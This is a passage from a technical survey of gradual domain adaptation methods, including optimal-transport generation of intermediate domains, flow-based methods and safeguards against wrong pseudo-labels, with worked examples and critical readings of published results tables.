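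The method scored 93.4% on Rotated MNIST and 90.5% on the Alzheimer's scans. The best competitors, which also used reinforcement learning, reached 92.8% and 89.3%. If the target is one of the age groups with 50 slices, the 1.2-point lead on the scans amounts to less than one image per run. The comparison also gives no spread between runs.

The lead over W-MPOT, listed at 89.1% and 88.3%, is even harder to interpret. Those figures and the ones for five older methods are identical to the 2024 results on both datasets, even though the newer experiments used four intermediate domains instead of two and rotations of up to 180 degrees instead of 90. The old results were probably copied, so the table does not compare the methods under the same conditions.

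Removing the policy network lowered accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 93.4% to 81.5%, and removing the feature split as well lowered it to 50.8%. The ablation does not include a version with the same features and a simple rule for choosing the path. Four candidates allow only 65 possible paths, counting every order and subset, and 15 pairwise distances are enough to compare them all. Eight candidates allow 109,601 paths, so a learned policy could be more useful for large pools, but no experiment used more than eight candidates.

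### Position, number and order

In its appendix, *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* tests these choices separately for FlowGDA, a method that moves features along learned paths.

When a single intermediate domain was used for a 60-degree rotation, placing it near the midpoint worked best and also gave the most consistent accuracy between runs. The midpoint makes the longest step as short as possible. Path length cannot explain the midpoint's advantage, because if distance is proportional to angle, the path is 60 degrees long wherever the domain lies between the ends.

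The table shows target accuracy in per cent as the number and order of the domains change. The last three rows rearrange the full chain.

| Intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 71.6 |
| One | 95.1 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Two | 96.5 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Four | 96.8 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Six | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
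| Neighbours swapped | 95.6 | 98.0 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 92.8 | 94.7 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Whole chain reversed | 90.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 69.2 |

The first two intermediate domains account for most of the gain on every dataset, although accuracy on Portraits still rose by more than a point from four domains to six. On Cover Type, a single intermediate domain was worse than none, even though the appendix describes the improvement as consistent. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* predicts a "sweet spot" at a moderately large number of domains, but these tests do not use enough domains to show a decline. In the reinforcement learning experiments, accuracy peaked at 94.1% with six candidates and fell to 93.2% with eight, but the target seems to have moved further away as the number of candidates grew.

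FlowGDA was about as accurate with the intermediate domains in random order as with none, and less accurate with them in reverse order. In reverse order, the model goes from the source straight to the domain nearest the target, back through the chain to the domain nearest the source, and then to the target. With six evenly spaced domains on a 60-degree rotation, this path is about 146 degrees long, slightly shorter than the random-order average of 160. But it contains two jumps of 51 degrees, while seven in ten random orders have no jump that long. As with the midpoint, the longest step predicts accuracy better here than the path length.

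A bad order hurts some adaptation methods much more than others. On Rotated MNIST, a random order lowered FlowGDA's accuracy by about 4 points and gradual self-training's by 48. FlowGDA returns to the labelled source data at every step, so a bad step does less damage to the labels FlowGDA relies on.

Mistakes near the start of the chain reduce accuracy the most. In the FlowGDA experiments, skipping training on the early pairs of domains reduced accuracy on Portraits from 87.6% to 83.1%. Skipping the middle pairs reduced it to 85.2%, and skipping the late pairs to 86.1%. Cover Type showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 76.1% for the full chain to 71.8%, 73.6% and 74.9% respectively. If there is only time to check part of an uncertain order, it therefore makes sense to start with the domains nearest the source.

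## Generating missing intermediate domains

Sometimes there is no intermediate data to sort. An archive may hold portraits from the 1930s and the 1970s but none from the decades between. An algorithm can generate the missing domains from the source and target data. The generated domains contain no new observations, only a guess about which source points became which target points and how they changed along the way. A model can adapt to these domains in small steps whether or not the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the model may learn to assign the wrong labels.

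### GOAT

He and colleagues built a generator called GOAT (Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport), which constructs a Wasserstein geodesic between two datasets and then runs gradual self-training along it:

1. Pass the source and target inputs through an *encoder*, the first layers of a network, to get a feature vector for each.
2. Compute the optimal transport plan $\gamma$ between the two sets of vectors.
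3. For each step $t = 1, \dots, T$ and each non-zero entry $\gamma_{ij}$, place a point of weight $\gamma_{ij}$ at $\frac{T-t}{T} z_i + \frac{t}{T} z_j$, where $z_i$ is the source vector and $z_j$ the target vector.
4. Self-train the classifier on each set of points in turn. The last set is the target itself.

Suppose the source has two class-A points at 0 and 1 and one class-B point at 4, and all three points then shift right by 3. The matching that minimizes total squared distance pairs 0 with 3, 1 with 4, and 4 with 7. Three steps give the following chain for a learner that puts its boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes.

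| Domain | Class A | Class B | Boundary after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Generated, one third of the way | 1, 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Generated, two thirds of the way | 2, 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Target | 3, 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

Every pseudo-label at each step is correct. Without the generated domains, the source boundary at 2.5 would put all three target points in class B.

The plan ignores the source labels and matches points by distance alone, so it can join points from different classes. A change in class proportions makes this unavoidable. Suppose the source has one class-A point at 0 and one class-B point at 4, while the target has two class-A points at 1.5 and 2.5 and one class-B point at 5.5. Each source point holds half of the mass, but each target point needs a third. The plan therefore fills the target point at 2.5 with one sixth of the total mass from each source point.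 Halfway along, the portion from 4 is at 3.25 and gets the label B. The new boundary is at 2.25, so the model mislabels the target point at 2.5. If the classes had kept equal shares, with half of the target mass at 5.5, no mass would have crossed between classes. The halfway boundary would then be at 3, and every target label would be right.

He and colleagues offer a filter for large datasets, where they use a regularised plan. They add up the weight each target point receives from each source class and can discard points where no class clearly leads. This would remove the point at 2.5, which receives equal weight from A and B, but not a target point that receives all its weight from the wrong class.

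If some intermediate domains are available, GOAT generates more between each pair of neighbouring domains. Three given intermediate domains leave four gaps between the source and the target, so generating three domains per gap adds twelve to the chain.

### Results with and without given domains

He and colleagues varied both the number of given domains and the number of generated domains per gap from zero to four. Each cell below shows target accuracy in per cent, first without generation and then with the best of the four generated settings. The second figure is slightly inflated, because a developer without target labels could not choose the setting by its target accuracy.

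| Given domains | Rotated MNIST, 45° | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 → 48.5 | 40.5 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 66.5 |
| 1 | 56.3 → 57.1 | 54.2 → 85.3 | 74.5 → 76.8 | 65.9 → 69.1 |
| 2 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.0 → 79.9 | 66.9 → 69.8 |
| 3 | 66.3 → 74.4 | 73.9 → 90.7 | 80.7 → 82.3 | 66.9 → 69.9 |
| 4 | 75.5 → 86.4 | 77.4 → 91.8 | 82.0 → 83.6 | 67.7 → 69.7 |

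On Color-Shift MNIST, generated intermediate domains can replace given ones. Accuracy was 79.1% with four generated domains and no given ones, about the same as the 77.4% (95% confidence interval ±7.2 points) with four given domains and no generated ones. This benchmark suits GOAT unusually well. The shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so a straight line from an original image to its shifted version passes through exactly the images of intermediate brightness. The optimal transport plan under squared distance also matches every image with its own shifted copy. GOAT works on features rather than pixels, but the features apparently preserve enough of this structure for the method to work.

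On Rotated MNIST, by contrast, generating domains when none were given lowered accuracy slightly, to between 47.2% and 48.5% depending on how many were generated. With one given domain, generation changed accuracy little. With two or more, it raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The best result, 86.4%, came from four given domains and three generated ones per gap.

The gains on the two real datasets were small. On Portraits they were about the size of the confidence intervals and depended on the number of generated domains. With two given domains, accuracy reached 79.9% with three generated domains per gap but only 77.2% with four, almost the same as with no generated domains. Real data helped more here, since four given domains without generation scored 82.0%, compared with 74.2% for four generated domains and none given.

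### Why rotation defeats a straight line

Suppose the end of a pen stroke lies 10 pixels from the centre of a digit. Turning the digit by 45 degrees moves that end by 7.7 pixels, while turning it by 9 degrees moves it by 1.6. Strokes in these images are only a few pixels wide, so averaging images 45 degrees apart leaves two faint strokes, while averaging images 9 degrees apart gives one slightly blurred stroke at about the right angle. Four given domains divide the 45-degree rotation into gaps of 9 degrees. Generated domains start to help once the real ones are close enough together, because a short section of a curve is nearly straight.

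An encoder can in principle map images to features where straight-line interpolation follows the rotation. As noted earlier, interpolating in the feature space of an autoencoder produced properly rotated digits. The accuracy experiments, however, use the first two convolutional layers of the classifier as the encoder. With kernels of 3 by 3 pixels, each feature depends on a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels, unless the layers also shrink the image. A stroke that moves nearly 8 pixels leaves that patch, so these features probably do little to make interpolation follow a 45-degree rotation.

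The choice of layer still matters for smaller gaps. In a test with two given domains and four generated ones per gap, He and colleagues found that interpolating raw images gave much lower accuracy than interpolating the output of the second convolutional layer. Accuracy rose up to that layer and then fell in deeper ones, possibly because the deeper layers were trained mainly on source labels and may already merge target images of different classes.

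The plan could also be at fault, so they compared four plans in the same setting: the optimal plan, a random plan with varying weights, a random plan with equal weights, and the true matching, which is known because every target image is a rotated copy of a source image. The random plans gave no real improvement over self-training on the given domains alone, while the optimal plan came close to the true matching. With ten digits, about 90% of random pairs join different classes, so most of the points they generate belong to no clear class. All four plans had the same number of self-training rounds, so the extra rounds cannot explain GOAT's advantage.

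This test used gaps of 15 degrees, where the optimal plan finds mostly good matches, so it does not show whether the failure at 45 degrees came from bent paths, wrong matches or both. Using the true matches across the full 45 degrees would separate the two explanations by leaving only the bent path as a possible cause.

Even a perfect encoder and an exact transport plan cannot supply information that the two end domains lack. In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, moving class 1 right along the top takes it as far as moving it down the left side. Stretching the horizontal axis by 1% would make the plan move it down. Generated halfway samples therefore show only the shorter route, and real ones are needed to show which route the classes took.

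### Mixing features under a teacher

An earlier method, GIFT (Gradual Interpolation of Features toward Target), uses the model's own predictions to choose the pairs. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* introduced it in 2021 for cases where no intermediate data exist. A *teacher*, at first the source model, pseudo-labels the target examples. GIFT pairs each source example with a target example that has the same label and mixes their feature vectors:

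$$\hat z = (1-\lambda) z_{\text{source}} + \lambda z_{\text{target}}.$$

The teacher then labels the mixtures, and a second model, the *student*, trains on the ones with the most confident labels. After a fixed number of training steps, the student becomes the new teacher and $\lambda$ increases slightly. Over the course of training, $\lambda$ goes from 0 (pure source features) to 1 (pure target features).

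Pairing within a label is meant to keep each point in its class, and random pairing that ignored labels did worse. Choosing pairs by feature distance as well as label gave about the same results as choosing randomly within a label. However, this pairing relies on the teacher's labels, which can be wrong. If the teacher mislabels a rotated 7 as a 1, GIFT pairs it with a source 1. The teacher then labels both endpoints 1, so the points between them may well pass the confidence filter. GOAT's plan does not depend on the teacher's labels, so it could still match that 7 correctly.

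The main tests used artificially altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares the target accuracy, in per cent, of GIFT and iterative self-training, which repeatedly retrains the model on the target examples it is most confident about.

| Change in the target | Source model | Iterative self-training | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 55–60° | 38.0 | 39.6 | 43.6 |
| Rescaled | 55.9 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
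| Moved by 0–100% of the maximum | 55.1 | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| Moved by 50–100% of the maximum | 26.2 | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Blurred | 35.1 | 31.1 | 54.5 |

GIFT's largest lead was on blurred images. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* attributes this to the target's lack of variety. Every target image was equally blurred, so iterative self-training had no mildly blurred images to start from. But the rotated target was almost as uniform, and GIFT led by only 4 points there, so the shape of the path from source to target may also matter. Mixing a sharp image with a blurred copy of itself gives a less blurred image, whereas mixing an upright image with a rotated copy gives two overlaid images instead of a partly rotated one. This comparison is only suggestive, because GIFT mixes the features of different images.

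On four datasets with natural shifts, GIFT had little or no advantage over iterative self-training. It was 1.0 point worse at recognising office objects in webcam pictures after training on product photographs, equal on satellite images, 0.7 points better at detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, and 1.4 points better on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. Real targets often contain both easy and hard examples, in which case iterative self-training can find intermediate examples within the target itself.

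Some methods generate whole images instead of mixed features. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* describes DLOW, which builds on the image translator CycleGAN and uses a weighted adversarial loss to control how far a generated image lies from each domain. CycleGAN trains two translators, one in each direction, and penalises differences between an original image and the version translated to the other domain and back. This keeps the content recoverable but does not ensure that a translated image keeps its class, because one translator could turn every 3 into an 8 and the other could reverse the change.

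### Learned flows

GOAT chooses pairs first and draws the paths afterwards. A *flow* describes all the paths at once, through a velocity $v(x, t)$ for every position and time, so that each point moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x, t).$$

Stopping the flow at intermediate times gives the intermediate domains.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* uses *normalising flows*, which are invertible maps whose effect on the density of the data can be calculated. For example, where the map stretches a region to twice its volume, the density halves. Invertibility partly protects the classes, because two different points can never end up in the same place. But a class can still end up in the wrong part of the target. In the square, for example, sliding right and sliding down are both smooth and invertible, so invertibility doesn't rule out either.

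A *gradient flow* chooses the velocity that most quickly reduces some measure of the difference between the moving data and the target. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two densities, the velocity is

$$v(x, t) = \nabla \log p_T(x) - \nabla \log p_t(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the moving points and $p_T$ that of the target. The first term pulls points towards regions where the target is dense, and the second pushes them away from crowded regions. If both densities are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and 4, every point starts moving right at speed 4 and slows down as the curves approach each other.

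With two classes, the pull can lead a point to the wrong cluster. Suppose source classes A and B are at 0 and 4, and both move right by 3, so the target has narrow clusters of equal size at 3 and 7. A class-B point at 4 is only 1 unit from the new class-A cluster and 3 units from its own, so the first term pulls it left, into class A. *Langevin dynamics*, a common way to simulate this flow, replaces the second term with random noise, which may take a very long time to move the point across to 7. Optimal transport avoids this mistake here because it matches all the points jointly, and sending 4 to 3 would mean moving the points at 0 to 7.

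GGF, a method Zhuang and colleagues published at ICLR in 2024, uses Langevin dynamics and adds terms that discourage samples from switching labels along the way. According to *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, the method transports the labels together with the samples. Terms that discourage label switching need some way to locate the classes, and if they rely on a classifier, it has to stay accurate as the data drifts. In the example, the source boundary is at 2, so the source classifier would still put a point at 3 in class B, and terms that relied on it would not discourage the move.

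The gradient flow also needs an estimate of the target density. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* argues that errors in this estimate can drive samples into regions where the target has few or no points. In its demonstration, a directly learned transport map produced samples closer to the true target samples than a flow based on an estimated density did.

### Transport without a density estimate

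The method that *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* proposed in February 2026, called E-SUOT, takes small transport steps towards the target without estimating its density. Each step looks for a new distribution $\rho$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\eta} W_2^2(\rho, p_t) + \mathbb{D}(\rho, p_T),$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is a divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term keeps the data near its present position and the second pulls it towards the target. An equivalent *semi-dual* form involves the two distributions only through averages, which a developer can compute from samples.

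In practice, E-SUOT first trains a network $w$ that acts as a reward for arriving at each location. It then trains a second network, $M$, to move each point to the place with the best balance between reward and effort:

$$\min_M\ \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x - M(x) \rVert^2 - w(M(x)).$$

Suppose a point is at 4 and the reward is $-(y-7)^2/2$, which is highest at 7. With $\eta = 1$ the point moves to 5.5, and with $\eta = 0.5$ only to 5. The method repeats both stages for each generated domain and trains the classifier on the moved points.

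In the original semi-dual problem, the two networks are trained against each other, and the best destination may not be unique. The proof of non-uniqueness uses a source cloud equally far from two target clouds, the same ambiguity as in the square. Adding entropic regularisation makes the optimal reward unique and lets the developer train the networks one after the other. This stabilises training, but the unique solution can still send a class to the wrong cluster.

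E-SUOT has no mechanism to prevent that. It assumes labels stay the same along the path and does not use pseudo-labels. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* lists this as a limitation under strong covariate shift, label shift or concept drift. The preference for short moves helps only where each class is nearer to its own future position than to another class's.

Generation can nevertheless help with rotation even when no intermediate domains are given. E-SUOT uses only source and target samples, and it raised accuracy from 58.4% to 72.1% at 45 degrees and from 36.8% to 51.0% at 60 degrees. The features may account for part of this result. All methods in this comparison used embeddings from UMAP, an algorithm that compresses data while trying to keep similar examples together. With these embeddings, GOAT reached 65.0% at 45 degrees. On Portraits, E-SUOT scored 86.4%, compared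 with 71.2% for the source model.

Most of the gain depended on the details of training. Training the two networks against each other without regularisation lowered accuracy on Portraits to 74.8%, and on both rotation tasks to below that of the unadapted source model. Computing a transport plan first and moving each source point to the average of its matches gave 83.9% on Portraits, but lowered accuracy at 45 degrees by a relative 13%. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with any of three alternatives lowered Portraits accuracy to between 79.8% and 81.2%.

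### FlowGDA

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* learns the velocity by ordinary regression. FlowGDA takes a pair of feature vectors, $z_l$ from one domain and $z_r$ from the next, picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and finds the corresponding point on the line between them. A network $u$ then learns to predict the displacement of the pair:

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(z_t, t) - (z_r - z_l) \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = (1-t) z_l + t z_r.$$

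This technique, *flow matching*, needs neither a density estimate nor a competing network. In its basic form, it can also correct crossed pairs. Suppose the data move from 0 and 4 to 3 and 7, but training pairs 0 with 7 and 4 with 3. The straight paths between these pairs cross at 3.5 halfway through, where one displacement is 7 and the other is −1. Their average, 3, minimizes the squared error, so the learned flow at that point matches the true shift instead of following either path.

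FlowGDA weakens this correction by adding inputs to the basic form. The network also receives the destination $z_r$ and the positions of the two domains in the chain. The current point, the time and the destination together determine the displacement exactly, since $z_r - z_l = (z_r - z_t)/(1-t)$ at any time before the end. Given the destination 7, the network can therefore predict 7 instead of the average, and the lines cross again. The training formulas also pair examples by their positions in two batches rather than through a transport plan, so the method needs another way to protect the classes.

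FlowGDA uses the true source labels at every step along the chain. A second velocity network moves the labelled source features towards the current domain, and FlowGDA adds a penalty when the fixed source classifier does not assign a moved point its original label. Training alternates between the velocity networks and the encoder, while gradually increasing how far the source points move, from zero to the full distance.

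A small penalty guarantees that the fixed classifier gets most of the moved source points right. The appendix proves that the share it gets wrong is at most $1/\log 2$, or about 1.44, times the average cross-entropy. The main text omits the $\log 2$, which makes the claim too strong. For example, a two-class classifier that gives every true label a probability of 0.49 has an error rate of 1 but a cross-entropy of only 0.71.

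FlowGDA's guarantee covers whether a source point keeps its label after the flow moves it, but not whether the target examples around it share that label. A source portrait of a woman could land among target portraits of men without penalty if the fixed classifier still labelled that region "woman". According to the paper, severe label shift or changes in a class's appearance weaken the anchor.

The ablation removed one component at a time. Figures are target accuracy in per cent.

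| Version | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| No penalty for losing the source label | 95.0 | 97.6 | 84.8 | 73.3 |
| No flow from the source | 95.5 | 98.0 | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Velocity depends only on position and time | 95.8 | 98.2 | 85.7 | 74.2 |
| Velocity and encoder trained together | 96.3 | 98.6 | 86.5 | 74.9 |

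Removing the label penalty reduced accuracy the most on every dataset, particularly on the two real ones, so the penalty does seem to matter. Its contribution is modest, though, between 1.6 and 2.8 points, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Giving the network the destination and domain positions improved accuracy despite the objection above, perhaps because the domain positions are useful on their own.

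The penalty's weight also needs tuning. On Portraits, accuracy rose from 84.8% with no penalty to 87.6% at a weight of 0.1, then fell to 86.0% at 0.5. Too large a weight keeps the features close to the source and limits how far they can adapt.

### Graphs

Every method so far represents examples as vectors, so a point halfway between two examples is easy to define. Defining a midpoint between two graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, requires first deciding which nodes correspond. The links also make a graph's nodes dependent on each other, so *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* classifies generators such as DLOW and interpolation by optimal transport as methods for independent examples.

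A chain of four nodes has links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. A second graph is the same chain with its nodes numbered differently, so its links are 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. Averaging the two graphs by node number gives all six possible links at half strength, which resembles neither graph. If node 1 is instead matched with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 1 and 4 with 3, the graphs are identical, and the graph halfway between them is the same chain.

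A Gromov–Wasserstein distance finds such matches by comparing relations within each graph rather than positions in a shared space. If $C_{ik}$ describes the link between nodes $i$ and $k$ in the first graph and $C'_{jl}$ the link between nodes $j$ and $l$ in the second, the plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (C_{ik} - C'_{jl})^2\, \gamma_{ij}\, \gamma_{kl}.$$

Linked nodes should therefore be matched to linked nodes. But structure alone may still leave the classes ambiguous. The chain fits equally well in reverse, and if its two ends belong to different classes, the reversed match swaps their labels. A *fused* version of the distance adds the difference between the features of matched nodes, which can distinguish the correct match from the reversed one if those features differ by class and do not drift too far.

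### Physical structures

For engineered objects such as bridges and beams, a developer can interpolate the object itself instead of its measurements. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (March 2026) addresses this kind of transfer and notes that several transport- and flow-based methods overlap with it conceptually.

A simple beam illustrates the difference. If only its length $L$ changes, its natural frequency is proportional to $1/L^2$, so if a beam of length 1 has frequency 1, a beam of length 2 has frequency 0.25. Averaging the two frequencies gives 0.625, but a beam of length 1.5 vibrates at 0.44. If frequency is the only feature, the average still matches a beam of length about 1.26. With several features that depend on length in different ways, a straight line between the measurements can pass through combinations that no real beam would produce.

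Suppose the task is to detect damage that lowers a beam's frequency by 10%. At length 1, healthy beams have a frequency of 1 and damaged ones 0.9, so a boundary at 0.95 separates them. At length 1.5, the frequencies are 0.44 and 0.40, so the same classifier would call every beam damaged. An engineer can simulate a healthy and a damaged beam at each length in between. Because the engineer chooses which beams are damaged, every simulated example has a true label, and the classifier needs no pseudo-labels until it reaches real measurements from the target. The remaining risk is that the simulation omits something else that lowers the real structure's frequency, such as a loose support or a change in temperature.

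## Keeping wrong pseudo-labels from spreading

Outside a simulation, the labels along a chain of intermediate domains are the model's own predictions. If the model labels a rotated 7 as a 1 and then trains on that label, it becomes more likely to make the same mistake in the next domain, and those mistakes go into the next training set.

Cross-entropy with hard labels makes this worse because the least confident labels have the most influence. A label with 55% confidence has 45 times as much influence on the model's score as one with 99%. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) points out that low-confidence labels are also wrong most often.

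The 10% confidence filter in plain gradual self-training removes some wrong pseudo-labels. Newer methods either choose pseudo-labels more carefully or make training less sensitive to the wrong ones.

### Accepting fewer labels

A stricter filter leaves fewer wrong labels but also less data. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound that separates these two effects. It splits the excess error on the target into five parts:

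- *coverage*, a penalty for the examples that the filter rejects
- *label error*, $\varepsilon_k$, the share of wrong labels among those accepted in round $k$
- the shift between domains
- the error from having a limited sample
- regularisation.

The argument behind the 2020 bound gives a rough idea of the trade-off between the first two. Every wrong label in the training set counts twice, and the model could also be wrong on any example the filter rejects. Suppose the model labels 1,000 examples, and its labels are wrong for 1% of the 500 it is most confident about, 5% of the next 300, 20% of the next 100 and 50% of the last 100. The table shows the resulting limits on the retrained model's error, assuming that a perfect classifier exists and ignoring sampling error.

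| Share accepted | Wrong labels among those accepted | Limit if all rejected examples may be wrong | Limit if at most a fifth of them are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 51% | 11% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 24% | 8% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 18% | 10% |
| 100% | 9.0% | 18% | 18% |

Filtering does not improve the limit if nothing is known about the rejected examples. It helps only if the model can learn from the accepted examples how to classify the rejected ones. In the last column, accepting 80% of the examples works best.

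A developer can filter pseudo-labels by a fixed confidence threshold or by a percentile, such as the most confident 80%. With a fixed threshold, the share of examples kept depends on the shift. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Question Answering with Masked Self-training* (2022) adapted a question-answering model in one step and found that a threshold of 0.9 kept more than 20% of the pseudo-labelled examples on one target dataset but less than 10% on another that seemed further from the source. The paper recommends lowering the threshold until about 40% of the examples pass in the first round.

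A percentile threshold fixes the coverage in advance, but the share of wrong labels then varies. Heidarizadeh and colleagues say they give the first theoretical justification for percentile thresholds. Under conditions they call mild, the coverage and label-error terms grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They report that experiments on several benchmarks support their analysis.

If each round adds its own term, logarithmic growth requires the term from round $k$ to shrink roughly like $1/k$. Terms that start at 1% would then add up to 3.6% over 20 rounds, compared with 20% if they stayed constant. Later rounds would need both cleaner labels and fewer rejections than earlier ones. A filter that always drops 10% does not meet this requirement, nor does a model that becomes less reliable farther from the source.

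### Shifting the loss gradually

*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* keeps training on the previous domain while it introduces the next. The model minimises

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{old}} + \rho\,L_{\text{new}},$$

where $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The current model also labels each small batch just before training on it, instead of labelling the whole domain at once. If early batches improve the model, later batches get better labels. If they make it worse, later batches get worse ones.

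Weighting the two losses is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two domains, which is the fading path from the mixed-digits experiment. It adds no examples at intermediate angles, so it cannot by itself bridge a large gap. In the published formula, the current model relabels both domains, so the old domain is not a fixed reference. The method also has to keep the old data, and with four steps it trains at five values of $\rho$ for every new domain.

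The method reached 97.6% accuracy on Rotated MNIST, compared with 83.8% for plain gradual self-training, and 87.1% on Portraits, compared with 82.6%. But both baseline figures match the 2020 ablation, in which the digits turned by 60 degrees rather than 45. On Cover Type, the text gives a lead of 4.3 points over the second-best method, but in the table that method is plain gradual self-training, which is only 0.7 points behind.

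In a second set of results, with four given intermediate domains, using the best number of weighting steps instead of none raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Rotated MNIST, 0.8 on Portraits and 1.0 on Cover Type, and did not change it on Color-Shift MNIST. Most of the improvement over plain self-training must therefore come from other parts of the system.

The schedule may matter more when there are no intermediate domains. On Rotated MNIST, raising $\rho$ in four equal steps gave 88.1%, compared with 84.1% for a constant $\rho$ of 0.5. But another table in the same paper gives 83.6% for what appears to be the same setting as the 88.1%, a discrepancy as large as the schedule's effect.

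The comparison on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, is fairer because every method started from the same network. As the damage gradually worsened, plain gradual self-training ended with a mean error of 28.1% and dynamic weighting with 15.5%. The best competing test-time adaptation method reached 15.6%.

### Training on perturbed inputs

*Adversarial training* prepares a model for small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. For each training example, an algorithm searches within a small radius $r$ for the change that raises the loss most, and the model trains on the changed input. This requires labels, so *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Shi and Liu, 2023) uses pseudo-labels. The paper measures accuracy on ordinary target images ("clean") and on images altered by an attacker ("adversarial").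 The figures are percentages, and Rotated MNIST is the 60-degree version.

| Training | Rotated MNIST, clean | Rotated MNIST, adversarial | Portraits, clean | Portraits, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradual self-training | 90.1 | 6.0 | 82.0 | 40.2 |
| Adversarial throughout, 10% filter | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial from a chosen domain, 5% filter | 97.2 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 77.3 |

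The method is designed to raise adversarial accuracy, but the rise in clean accuracy is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers it. Shi and Liu attribute this rise to the wrong pseudo-labels. They compared pairs of runs that used identical pseudo-labels on a given domain, with only one run training adversarially on it. The adversarial run was more accurate on that domain except at the very start of the chain, where nearly all the labels were right.

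Their theoretical example shows how this can happen. Two bell-shaped classes of equal size lie on a line, and the best threshold is midway between them, where data are sparse. After the inputs shift, the old threshold is slightly off. Ordinary training on the old threshold's pseudo-labels reproduces that threshold exactly, because it makes no errors on its own labels. Adversarial training counts every point within $r$ of the threshold as an error, so it moves the threshold by at most $r$ towards the sparse region.

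If $r = 0.1$ and the classes move 0.05 per step, the threshold catches up at every step. If they move 0.2 per step, the threshold falls another 0.1 behind each time. The radius $r$ should therefore be at least as large as the drift per step, but small compared with the distance between the classes.

Most of the gain in clean accuracy on Rotated MNIST depended on when adversarial training began. With the same filter, adversarial training added only 0.5 points when used throughout, but 6.6 when started at the ninth domain. Shi and Liu chose the starting point using a validation set from the target domain, which a developer without target labels could not do. The starting point affected the gain less on Portraits. The method is also slow, because each training update takes about 20 times as much computation with a search of 20 gradient steps, the length of their attack.

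When the filter rejected 5% of the pseudo-labeled examples instead of 10%, adversarial training improved but plain self-training got worse, presumably because adversarial training gains more from the extra data than it loses from the extra wrong labels.

Shi and Liu also prove a bound that adds up the error from each step. It includes a term for how well any model can fit the pseudo-labels, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that the new model fits every one perfectly.

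### Optimising against nearby distributions

Adversarial training perturbs each input separately. Distributionally robust optimisation allows the whole dataset to shift, and picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. If the next domain is within that distance, the classifier's error on it can't exceed that worst case. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* applies this method at each step, but only over distributions from a family with known properties, such as a gap between the classes.

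Let $g(s)$ be the lowest worst-case error that any allowed classifier can achieve within distance $s$. If the error limit after one step is $u_t$, the limit after the next is

$$u_{t+1} = g(2\lambda u_t + \Delta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of changing a label, measured as a distance. Wrong pseudo-labels put the search in the wrong place, so the radius has to grow with the previous error.

The error stays bounded for a chain of any length if $g$ does not rise too steeply. If $g(s) \leq s/(3\lambda) + \alpha$ for some constant $\alpha$, the final error is at most $3\alpha + \Delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\Delta = 0.015$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 6%. If $g$ were three times as steep, the bound would more than double at each step, and a bound that started at 2% would pass 100% at the fifth step.

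Restricting the family keeps $g$ from rising too steeply. Without the restriction, in the worst case only the points nearest the boundary move across it, which causes many errors for a very small average movement. This can't happen if the family allows only two round Gaussian clouds, because each cloud has to move as a whole.

For two such clouds with spread $\sigma$, each centred at least $L$ from the midpoint, the theorem bounds the error by $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ for a chain of any length, provided no step exceeds $L/3$. This bound is weak unless the clouds are very far apart. At $L = 3\sigma$ the bound is 61%, although the best classifier is wrong on only 0.13% of the data. The bound falls below 5% only when $L$ exceeds $7.3\sigma$.

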